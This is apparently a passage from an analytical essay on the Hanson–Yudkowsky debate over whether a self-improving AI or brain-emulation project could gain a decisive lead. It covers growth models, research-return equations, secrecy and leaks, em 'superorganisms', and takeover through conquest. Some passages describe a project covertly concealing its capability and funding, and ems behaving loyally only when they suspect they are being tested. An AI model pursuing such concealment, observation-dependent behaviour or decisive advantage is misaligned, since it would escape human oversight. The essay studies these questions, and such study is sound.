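A commenter on the June post raised a harder problem. Farms and factories are difficult to hide and fairly easy to copy, but a program can stay on its owner's server, where outsiders have great difficulty figuring out how it works. Shulman made a similar point in November, writing that firms and armies often keep technical secrets for months or years, particularly when the people involved support the organization's aims. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists sympathized with communism, but counterintelligence against the Nazis was more successful.

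Hanson replied that he had not said that secrets are never kept, only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but it is not enough to support his forecast of a one-year lead. A project can leak far more than early humans did and still keep its most important methods secret for several years.

### What past growth eras suggest

Hanson also argues from long-run economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of total world output going back to two million B.C. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked out early output from population estimates. Hanson found that a few eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, describe the data well.

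To join two eras, he combines the output of the old way of life, x, with that of the new one, y, using the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger value makes the switch more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit for the arrival of farming is 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor. For industry it is 0.094, probably because industry and farming helped each other. The fitted eras are below, with the growth of animal brains added for comparison.

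| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | about 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He said the doubling time was heading toward 6.3 years but had not reached it because the move to industry was slow and still under way.

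Each era grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the last. Another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If the industrial era lasts as many doublings as the era of brain growth did, the next jump would come around 2072. Within six years of anyone noticing the change, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

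These figures describe whole economies, and Hanson draws two lessons from them about takeovers. Large populations shared even the greatest accelerations in history, as when farming and industry spread, and single inventions are small next to the world economy. He noted in IEEE Spectrum that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology of the period changed it much. A system with so many interacting parts tends to improve smoothly, because even a very large gain in one part does little for the whole.

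But in the growth model, the start of a new era also looks rather like a foom. A small sector grows at the new, faster rate inside the old economy, too small to notice in the totals, until it outweighs everything else. In the farming and industrial eras, outsiders could join the growing sector, which kept any one group from taking charge. The history of growth eras is therefore evidence against a takeover only if the next fast-growing sector is as open as the earlier ones were.

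The forecast is also uncertain. Hanson tested his method by using only the data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next hundred years. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold increase in output, but the actual increase was 37-fold. A simpler model, which added four growth curves together, predicted a 35-fold increase. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he admits that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras is "pretty poor". In the abstract of a later version of the growth paper, he describes the evidence as only weakly suggesting a new era within the next century.

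Some critics reject this way of reasoning altogether. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* imagines a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York and asks whether it would kill everyone on Earth. People would answer by working out what the bomb does, not by pointing out that past economic transitions took years, and the post argues that they should treat a self-improving AI the same way. Hanson replied in the comments that the critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates of change and was only appealing to uncertainty.

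Yudkowsky had made a related objection in 2008. He argued that human thought produced past trends, so there is little reason to expect them to continue once minds that run a million times faster take over the work. Hanson defended his concepts by saying they came from research on economic growth, which thousands of people had tested over decades. This is a better defense of the concepts than of the forecast, because those researchers had only two or three such transitions to study.

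### The fifteen objections in the book

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson spends only about a page on local explosions, a scenario he says reminds him of "a super-villain comic book plot". For one to happen, he argues, a team would have to be the first to discover a set of innovations in AI architecture far more powerful than any now known, and keep it secret for long enough. The innovations would also have to be broad enough in their effects to put that team ahead of everyone else combined, including every other AI.

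In a later version of the argument, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson adds that the AI must manage enormous internal coordination problems and must be an agent with plans of its own. The critic replies that a superintelligence could easily do both, and could build its own economy from scratch. A commenter under the post objects that the AI becomes superintelligent only after the explosion, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the early stages.

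The book then lists fifteen reasons to think a local explosion unlikely, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in full. Five of them concern AI and other complex systems. Hanson writes that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture has made only a modest difference to performance, and that proposals for new architectures are increasingly rare. Progress in algorithms seems to depend on progress in hardware. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where many capable details matter more than the overall design. He also expects that very smart AI will still have many biases. If these claims are right, no single idea would let a small team overtake everyone else.

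Hanson explained his reasoning to Open Philanthropy. A brain seems to contain many different modules, and one task may use several of them, so improving one module does little for the whole. If a task spends equal time in each of ten modules, for example, doubling the speed of one shortens the task by only 5%. Open Philanthropy's staff thought a different route to a takeover was more plausible. A few insights might produce an AI that quickly learns how to improve itself in many areas. A fairly simple learning method would then have created a system as complicated as Hanson expects.

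This reply is serious because Hanson's comparison with cities shows only that the finished system is complicated. He answered in the interview that the past half-century of ordinary software should be the benchmark unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to be different. The claim about hardware has a further weakness. If better hardware drives progress, a small team is unlikely to win, but a government or company that owns much of the world's hardware might. All of these claims can be checked directly against the decade of AI research since the book appeared.

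Six of the objections concern human brains and culture. Human and primate brains seem to differ only modestly, and at first the difference let humans innovate faster but didn't directly make them better at tasks. Humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, and a small change in the brain may have been enough to pass the threshold for doing so. Humans are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors, and many of their supposed biases are useful in a complex social life. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but Hanson thinks this is because each task draws on many modules, not because the brain has one general ability that an engineer could improve.

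If this is right, human evolution is not an example of a single mind growing powerful by improving its own design. But the threshold claim can support the other side. It means that a small change in the brain once made an enormous difference to which species ended up in charge, and Hanson gives no reason why there could not be another, higher threshold. In the interview with Open Philanthropy, he allows that a large enough community of AIs might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, although he points out that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily.

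The remaining four objections concern the economics of research. Hanson says that the world underfunds research, but not vastly, and that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research. He also says that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. If so, an AI somewhat smarter than its rivals would get somewhat more research done, but far less than everyone else combined. But this evidence comes from differences between humans, so we can infer little from it about a mind well outside the human range, or about a million copies of one very good researcher.

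Apart from a general reference to his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson cites sources for only three of the fifteen claims: Grace (2013) on algorithms and hardware, Hampshire and colleagues (2012) on mental modules, and Alston and colleagues (2011) and Ulku (2004) on research funding. He asserts the other twelve without support, including the claims that architecture has mattered little and that geniuses do not drive research. Romeo Stevens, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, complained that Hanson states the sourced claims much more strongly than the cited works do. Muehlhauser, who considers Hanson among the best-informed critics of the local explosion, said he definitely agreed.

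Another commenter, J Storrs Hall, thought that Hanson was probably right about foom but that his style of argument led him to some very shaky conclusions elsewhere, such as the idea that brain emulation will arrive before other kinds of AI. Hall expected a more ordinary feedback loop, in which money and talent pour into AI once it visibly works, and the results attract more of both. This happened in aviation after the Wright brothers demonstrated their airplane in Paris. Such a loop can be very fast, but it also speeds up the leader's competitors.

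## The case that a leader's advantage would snowball

Hall described a feedback loop that runs through a whole industry. Yudkowsky had in mind a loop inside a single project, whose improvements go straight back into its own research and reach nobody else. Carl Shulman then argued that such a loop could arise in Hanson's scenario, among ems no smarter than the humans they were copied from.

### A loop that past growth did not contain

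In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Yudkowsky explains the idea with bonds. A man buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. His total earnings rise in a straight line, y = m·t. If he instead buys more bonds with each payment, the rate at which he earns depends on what he has already earned, dy/dt = m·y, and his total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thinks human history lacks the most important reinvestment of this kind, because people did not use science and tools to build better brains.

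One round of self-improvement isn't enough to make an advantage snowball. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. EURISKO, an AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few further improvements before it stalled. Steady growth at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Yudkowsky calls this narrow gap between stalling and taking off the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

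Yudkowsky's evidence for takeoff comes partly from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Natural selection, which works without insight, seems to have reached human intelligence without hitting diminishing returns. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a reply from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later took up Hanson's side of the argument. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy gains untouched, whereas AI companies will look for useful gains from the start. That makes the jump from chimpanzee to human a poor guide to how suddenly AI will improve, though it doesn't show that returns will fall.

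Yudkowsky's clearest example involves computer chips. Suppose that chip speeds double after every 18 months of engineering work, and that the engineers themselves run as software on the chips they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine calendar months and the one after that four and a half. The infinite series of doublings fits into three years. Yudkowsky says this will not happen, because physics sets limits. He uses the example to show that faster chips help engineers who run on them far more than engineers who only use them. He guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future might cut the 18 months to 17. Chips that were six doublings better would make the software engineers' progress 64 times faster.

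Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. He also argued that new concepts are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted humans. Hanson granted that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job of predicting them. This concession is significant because his method could then have missed the one takeover that both men accept.

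### When one project pulls away

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the dispute as a question about how much more thinking power a mind gets back when it invests its thinking in improving itself. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. In a bomb, k might be about 2.3. Yudkowsky places his own view well above 1 and Hanson's just above 1, where machines gradually speed up a world economy that no single AI dominates.

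High returns alone don't put one project ahead of the rest. Knowledge has long helped people produce more knowledge, yet the leading country has not left all the others behind. Yudkowsky, like Hanson, explains this by the spread of knowledge across borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned.

| | One project pulls away | Everyone advances together |
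|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade improvements freely |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| New discoveries | Leaders keep them secret | Owners earn more by selling them |
| Main source of progress | The AI's work on itself | The whole economy of AIs, and published research |
| Very large minds | Stay unified as they grow | Split into parts with their own goals |
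| Result | A seven-day lead becomes a decisive one | Leads stay small, and nobody coordinates the whole |

Yudkowsky leans toward the left-hand column, mainly because he thinks high enough returns would outweigh everything else in the table. He illustrates this with an extreme case that he doesn't believe himself. If a simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in the same five seconds, and its owner wouldn't sell it for a billion dollars because keeping it secret for those five seconds would be worth far more. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. That evidence and Hanson's argument that AI designs will become more alike moved Yudkowsky "significantly" toward taking the right-hand column seriously.

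All ems would be models of human brains, so a better way of running one would probably work for the rest, and a rival who obtained the method could use it at once. But the leader would not have to publish it. Biological humans would fall behind whether or not the leader published it, because they cannot install the improvements.

### Copies as the leader's research staff

Shulman's guest post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", from November 2008, starts from Hanson's prediction that a project will begin selling ems once they cost much less than skilled human workers. At that point, Shulman noted, the project can also use them to staff its own laboratory. It can run a copy of one of its engineers at high speed until she has mastered an unfamiliar part of the design, then copy her many times. Skilled workers are then no longer scarce, and only the supply of computers limits the research.

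He defined three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the design of ems. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing equipment the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much research the project has done. So

ds/dt = h · e(s)

The right-hand side is the number of ems at work. Their research reduces the hardware each em needs, so the same hardware can run more ems, which speeds up research.

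Shulman did not give a formula for e. A convenient choice is e = c·s^a, where c is a constant and a measures the returns to research. If a is 1, doubling the total research doubles the number of ems that the hardware can run. If a is 0.5, the number rises by only about 41%. The stock of knowledge then grows at the rate h·c·s^(a−1), which gives three kinds of growth:

- When a is below 1, the growth rate falls as s rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
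- When a equals 1, the growth rate is constant, and s doubles every ln 2/(h·c) years.
- When a is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. If s starts at s₀, it becomes infinite after s₀^(1−a)/((a−1)·h·c) years.

Suppose a project has already done 10,000 researcher-years of work and has enough hardware to run 10,000 ems. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on *a*.

| Value of a | First doubling of s | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to reach 1 million researcher-years |
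|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | 18 years |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 years |

In the last row, s becomes infinite after two years.

With this choice of e, extra hardware doesn't change which of the three kinds of growth occurs. Ten times as much hardware only divides every time in the table by ten, so Shulman wasn't quite right that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would bring "an immediate explosion". His worry is still reasonable, because a leader needs a large burst of progress to get far ahead of its rivals, and it can have one even when returns are diminishing. With ten times the hardware, the project in the top row reaches a million researcher-years in 1.8 years, as fast as the project in the bottom row does without the extra hardware.

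The infinite growth is partly a product of the mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that real improvement comes in rounds, since a new system has to exist before it can help design the next one. Growth can become infinite only if the rounds shrink toward zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into a year, and growth stays finite however much each round achieves. Em engineers would have to test whether each new version of an em stayed sane, so their rounds would have a minimum length. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

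The project would need a lot of hardware. A government might supply it, perhaps after seizing the project. Shulman also thought the project could raise money for it quietly. Its ems could write music, books and computer games, which an existing company would sell online without revealing who had made them. Or the project could approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled spare servers, and prove its success by having a very fast em write a complex text as soon as they asked for one.

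James Miller's guest post on the same day suggests that such secrecy would be harder to keep. Miller expected the first em to be slow and extremely expensive. A group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, just to show that its em worked, and the em might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Everyone would then expect cheap ems within their lifetimes, and governments might spend trillions racing to build them. Christiano similarly argues that, in AI generally, mediocre self-improvers will come before great ones. An early warning would bring in more competitors, but it would not guarantee that any of them stayed close to the leader.

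### A rival six months behind

Shulman's equation describes a single project. The two-project version below is this author's own illustration. Suppose a rival has the same hardware, starting knowledge and value of a, but starts six months later. If nothing leaks, the rival is always where the leader was six months earlier. How much that lead is worth depends on a.

When a is 0.5, the leader has 1.56 times the rival's knowledge on the day the rival starts, but only 1.09 times as much ten years later. When a is 1, the ratio stays at 1.65 forever. When a is 1.5, the ratio starts at 1.78, reaches 36 about five weeks before the leader's growth would become infinite, and then rises without limit.

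Now suppose that some of the leader's knowledge leaks. In the case of steady doubling, let both projects grow at the rate g, and let the rival also pick up a fraction λ of the gap each year:

ds₁/dt = g·s₁

ds₂/dt = g·s₂ + λ(s₁ − s₂)

If u is the rival's knowledge as a share of the leader's, these equations reduce to du/dt = λ(1 − u). The growth rate g cancels out, so how fast the rival catches up depends only on λ. If λ is 1 per year, the remaining shortfall halves every 8.3 months. The leader goes from having 1.65 times the rival's knowledge to 1.06 times within two years, and the ratio then approaches 1. But fast growth makes a short lead more dangerous. If g were 10 per year instead of 1, a six-month head start would give the leader about 150 times the rival's knowledge before any of it leaked, and the leader might use that advantage while it lasted.

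When a is above 1, a rival that is nearly level keeps closing the gap only as long as the leakage rate λ is larger than (a − 1) times the leader's growth rate. That growth rate keeps rising, so any fixed leakage rate eventually becomes too small. The ratio can return to 1 and stay there only if a is no higher than 1 or leaks speed up along with the research.

It isn't clear whether leaks would keep pace with em research. Staff who change jobs and suppliers who talk to other customers spread knowledge at a human pace, while the ems in the laboratory may be working a thousand times faster. But someone who stole the leader's files could give a rival nearly everything at once, which a steady leak rate λ doesn't capture. Hanson and Shulman therefore disagree about the returns to research on ems and how fast that research would leak, neither of which anybody had measured.

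### What it costs to keep an em at home

Being able to produce ems cheaply is not enough to make a leader's advantage snowball because, as Hanson points out, each em kept at home costs the leader the rent that em could earn elsewhere. But his argument leaves out the harm that renting out ems could do to the leader's monopoly.

Shulman said a project that sold the technology would lose sole control of it, because intellectual property rights are not secure. The project would then face competition in markets it could have monopolized, and its profits would collapse. If an em earns $300 a day more than it costs to run, renting out 10,000 of them would earn a profit of about $1.1 billion a year. If the monopoly is worth $5 trillion and renting adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing it, the expected loss is $500 billion, so the leader should not rent out its ems. If it had enough hardware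 and customers for five million ems, a year's profit would be about $550 billion, and renting would be worth the risk. Hanson's prediction that the revenue will be irresistible is therefore more plausible for a leader with a lot of hardware than for one that is just starting out.

Yudkowsky added that many information companies keep their source code private and sell only services or products. A leader could do the same by running em lawyers on its own servers and selling their advice. It could also refuse to rent em engineers to potential competitors. It would then earn income without supplying researchers to its rivals, which weakens Hanson's argument that selling leads to leaks. However, it could not easily hide that it had ems, and the news would draw investment to its rivals.

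Hanson also accused Shulman of assuming the project would hoard wealth as if preparing for war. Shulman replied that a firm interested only in profit would wait too, because further research in private would greatly increase the value of what it owned. This is a good answer because it shows that the lead could grow even if nobody in the laboratory wanted to rule the world.

Capital markets could fund a rival, as Miller argued, but its human engineers would need years for work that fast ems might finish in days. His argument also assumes that the rival will still be in business when the loans fall due, which is part of the dispute. Shulman noted a similar problem with lending to the leader. The leader could promise absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, its creditors would have to trust it to pay because no court could force it to.

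### If ideas get harder to find

A leader's advantage will snowball only if returns to research stay high, and David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that they will. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and labor into them. Thorstad argues that better researchers would not solve this, because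 the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

Thorstad adds several other obstacles. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. The components on chips are approaching the size of atoms, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Bostrom had presented emulation as one route to an explosion. Thorstad agrees that the first working em might improve rapidly, for example when engineers simplify its model of the brain, but he sees no reason to think the improvements would last long enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that if AI improves more slowly, other groups have more time to compete for power, and a singleton becomes harder to predict.

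Thorstad also says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Many AI researchers don't seem to find it so extraordinary. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median researcher in one survey gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. This is opinion, not evidence about returns, but it suggests the starting probability should not be tiny.

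A stronger reply is that diminishing returns can slow research without stopping an explosion. Shulman's equation already allows for them. An explosion depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. In Thorstad's own example, the research needed to sustain each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014. But if capacity doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold over that period. Human engineers did not multiply with the chips, so companies had to hire more of them. Engineers who ran on the chips could have become millions of times more numerous or faster, far more than enough to offset the added difficulty. The example shows that an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity can accompany very high returns, though it doesn't measure the returns to research on em software, and new chips also need factories and materials.

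Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this reply into a model of AI research with fixed computing hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. Ideas get harder to find, and parallel teams duplicate some of each other's work. An explosion requires high returns on two kinds of progress. Better capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and better efficiency lets the same hardware do more of the tasks AI can already handle. Each return must exceed 1, meaning that doubling total research must more than double its contribution to the next round. Both are needed because the remaining human tasks limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves. Using data on current AI, Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of simulated cases.

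Ems would simplify this test. A faithful copy of an engineer can do every mental task the engineer could, so capability is complete from the first day, and only the returns on efficiency, which correspond to *a* in Shulman's equation, remain in doubt. However, Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments that need their own computing power. An em project would have many of these, because it would have to run each new version to find out whether it worked.

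Hanson himself expects easy savings first and scarce ones later, which implies that *a* would start high and then fall, much as Thorstad says of emulation. But if the easy savings cut the hardware each em needs by a factor of a thousand, hardware that once ran 10,000 em researchers would run ten million before progress slowed. That burst might be enough for a leader that had it to itself. Rivals with working ems could look for the same savings, so the outcome depends largely on whether they got their first em before the leader's burst ended.

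## Whether copies of one person would act as one power

A world of many powers could end up with one ruler even if no project gets far ahead in research. Copies of the same person might cooperate so closely that each clan acts as a single power, and a few of these clans might then merge or conquer the rest. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues this largely from Hanson's own economics. His "superorganism" is a group of related ems, each willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims.

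### Workers who accept deletion

Human output varies a great deal with sleep, boredom and distraction. Shulman suggests saving an em's state regularly and keeping the version from the moment when it worked best. For each short job, the group runs a fresh copy of that version, deletes it when the job is done, and uses the computer for the next copy. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer work, a copy first learns the material, and the group saves a new version to use for each part of the job.

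The group can also experiment with training. It could teach a skill to thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. It could alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would leave an em impaired or mentally ill, but the group needs only a few that help. These gains accumulate, whereas working at peak is a one-time improvement. If a method works only on the person it was developed for, rivals cannot use it.

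An em who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape this treatment, so Shulman's argument requires that some people would not. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman acknowledges, the survey did not cover a copy that exists alongside the original. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an em who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to each other. If she is about to split in two and cares equally about both copies, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

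Builders can test a copy for this loyalty with psychological tests, staged situations and inspections of its software, then make as many workers as they like from the version that passes. Experience might later change a worker's values, so each one agrees to end after a limited time and be replaced by a fresh copy. Hanson expects ems to agree to similar tests, in simulations they cannot tell from reality. An em in any unusual situation would suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. This would make ems reliable workers but the tests less informative, because a disloyal em would behave well too.

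Shared aims also protect a group's investment in a new em when courts cannot. Suppose a group spends heavily to develop a better engineer. If her copies multiply freely, they compete their wages down to the cost of hardware, and the group never recovers its money. Software companies rely on copyright to prevent this. Shulman expects much more piracy of ems than of software, because labor is a far larger share of business costs than any program is today. Copies who share the group's aims would limit their number to whatever is most profitable, even without legal enforcement.

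### Outbidding everyone else

When wages are at subsistence, these advantages lead to dominance. Ann's clan needed only a 3% lead over Bea's to take every client, and a loyal group that always works at its peak could have a much larger lead. Suppose the group checks 200 documents a day on a computer that rents for $100 a day, while an em who looks after her own interests checks 100. As the group rents more computers, the price of checking a document falls. At 55 cents, the group still earns $110 a day from each computer, while the independent em earns $55 and cannot pay her rent. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would soon make up most of the em population in an unregulated market.

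A country could ban such groups. But if economies double within weeks, a neighbor that allowed them might soon have most of the world's wealth and weapons, and other countries might drop their bans to keep up. Bostrom adds in *Superintelligence* (2014) that these groups have the greatest advantage where the law protects ems. If nobody may delete an em without its consent, an ordinary employer has to support obsolete workers indefinitely, while a superorganism's members volunteer to be deleted. Where employers may delete anyone, the advantage is smaller and comes mainly from needing less supervision and having less office politics.

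The gap would also be smaller in the world Hanson describes, because his ems are not especially attached to the survival of each copy. Spurs, the copies that last a workday or less, can accept their end by regarding it as an afternoon they won't remember, without being devoted to a billion relatives. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, so ordinary firms in his scenario already get much of the benefit that Shulman attributes to superorganisms.

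### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that can be installed in every part of a large organization with almost no effort. Hanson doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He sees the same pattern in nature and society, where values are more unified in one brain than across a species, and in a team or firm than across a nation.

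He adds that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and that resetting workers wastes what they learn. Copies assigned to different tasks become good at different things, and there may be no easy way to merge their skills afterward. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Evolution and culture have long fitted human minds to loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably sacrifice something else, such as mental agility.

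Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains cheaply. Before it is copied, an em can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Clans need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from stealing their members and enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies would cost little more. He accepts that workers copied from the same trained em would coordinate a bit better, but concludes that this would make em organizations somewhat larger at most.

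### Are copies like families?

Hanson's evidence from species and nations is weak when applied to exact copies. Human relatives become less alike as a family grows. Full siblings share about half their genes by descent, first cousins an eighth, and second cousins a thirty-second. A clan of copies can grow to a billion members without becoming less alike in this way. The cells of a human body carry nearly identical genes and cooperate by the trillion, and the brain, Hanson's own example of unity, consists of such cells. Firms have trouble growing partly because employees and owners want different things, and fresh copies of a tested worker would remove much of that trouble. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or an identical twin.

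But copies that are alike won't necessarily act as one. A commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that it matters which values they share. Two copies of a selfish man have the same character, but if only one computer is left, each wants it for himself. Hanson expects ems to identify with their clan as a matter of course but to put more energy into identifying with their job and team. In a passage from the book that Econlib quotes, he predicts that copies who split up to carry out a shared plan will feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree will feel like different people. So most clans might never become superorganisms. But a few would be enough for competition to make superorganisms common, just as a few willing lawyers were enough to fill a whole profession.

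Bryan Caplan, the economist who wrote the Econlib review, doubts that ems would form clans. He expects them to be robot-like and to serve their human owners, which would change who holds power but not necessarily disperse it. Bostrom points out that a superorganism's members need not be copies of one person if they are all fully committed to the same goal. A million obedient ems owned by one company would therefore form a superorganism with a human at the head, while copies of one person owned by rival companies would not. Groups copied from different people would also avoid the limits of a single person's talents, which training alone cannot remove.

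Hanson has a better argument from the history of families. Strong family clans were good at cooperating, he says, but industrial economies suppressed them because clans kept people from moving to new cities and jobs and from dealing fairly with outsiders. He expects em firms and cities to be wary of relying on any one clan for the same reasons. This history shows that a loyal group can lose to a looser, more flexible one, which Shulman's bidding argument leaves out. It is less clear who would suppress the most loyal clans if they already ran the strongest states.

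The objection about lost learning also applies to exact copies. Suppose a thousand copies spend a year in a thousand different jobs. The group can discard what they learned, or keep a thousand versions, each with a year of different experience since the group tested the original. Retesting might be affordable for mass labor, since a $1 million test adds only a dollar per worker if the group makes a million workers from the tested version. Retesting would be far more expensive per head for senior managers, whose value comes from long experience that few others share. The people making a clan's decisions could therefore be the hardest to keep loyal by resetting them.

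*What fully automated firms will look like* describes firms of AI copies that avoid this problem by pooling everything each copy learns, including knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Ems could do this only if someone learned how to merge brains with different experiences. Hanson treats mind merging as a variation on his main scenario.

### Experiments with copies of AI models

Ems don't exist, but researchers have tested AI language models in situations that bear on both men's claims. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers gave nine models a score for how similar the other player was to them. Most of the models always betrayed a player described as 0% similar and always cooperated with one described as 100% similar.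 Shulman's argument depends on something like this willingness to treat a copy as an ally.

The effect is unreliable, though. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated game in which players contribute to a common fund. They told each model either that it was playing against "another AI agent" or that it was playing against itself. What the models were told significantly changed how much they cooperated, but the change could go in either direction.

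Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to selfishness. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested agents on bomb-defusing puzzles. A single GPT-5.6-Luna agent with all the information and tools solved 90% of them. Three agents that had to share the same information with one another solved 41%, mostly because they failed to coordinate. These results support Hanson's claim that agents with common aims still have to do much of the work of coordinating. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a cooperative team leaves a problem for the others to deal with. This can happen even when every member has been through alignment training.

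Agents do still worse as a group when they work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai (2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each agent served its own user. Across 77 scenarios involving shared budgets, calendars, bookings and software releases, the single agent produced better group results in all four environments. Letting teammates talk to each other narrowed the gap but did not close it. Copies of an em working for rival firms might have similar trouble, even if they cared about each other.

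But the remedies in these studies centralize authority, which is not encouraging for anyone who wants power to stay dispersed. Paliskara and Namchittai got better results from a single coordinator, and *Aligning AI Teams* concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility. A clan could respond to poor coordination in the same way, by giving its center more authority. All of this evidence comes from language models doing short tasks, though, and ems would have human motives and long, separate careers.

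### From large groups to a single world order

If Shulman is right up to this point, the result is a world of united clans that are still rivals. A thousand clans of equal size would each have a tenth of a percent of the world's resources. Loyalty within each clan does not create a singleton, so Shulman must also show that the clans would form one through conquest or agreement.

He illustrates conquest with two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals on the attacking side would face a 90% chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss is no worse than the deletions of a normal working day. It can run its members again once it has rebuilt the hardware, and if its economy doubles every three weeks, it recovers from a 90% loss in about ten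 weeks. Threats that deter human governments might therefore not deter a superorganism.

The example assumes only two powers. If a third power of equal size stays out of the war, it ends up about ten times as large as the attacker, before counting anything the attacker captures. By the time the attacker has regrown, the third power has also grown tenfold. A superorganism that cares about its long-term aims should find that alarming even if none of its members fear death. Hanson likewise expects ems to fear the destruction war causes more than dying in it.

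Bostrom describes another way one power could come to dominate a world of many. Em researchers might invent self-improving AI and set off a second technological transition. If research by then runs thousands of times faster than human research, a power only a few days ahead could complete the transition before its rivals and gain a decisive advantage. It might also be more willing to use that advantage, since backups make retaliation less frightening. He notes that the lead would not be decisive if leaks sped up as much as research did.

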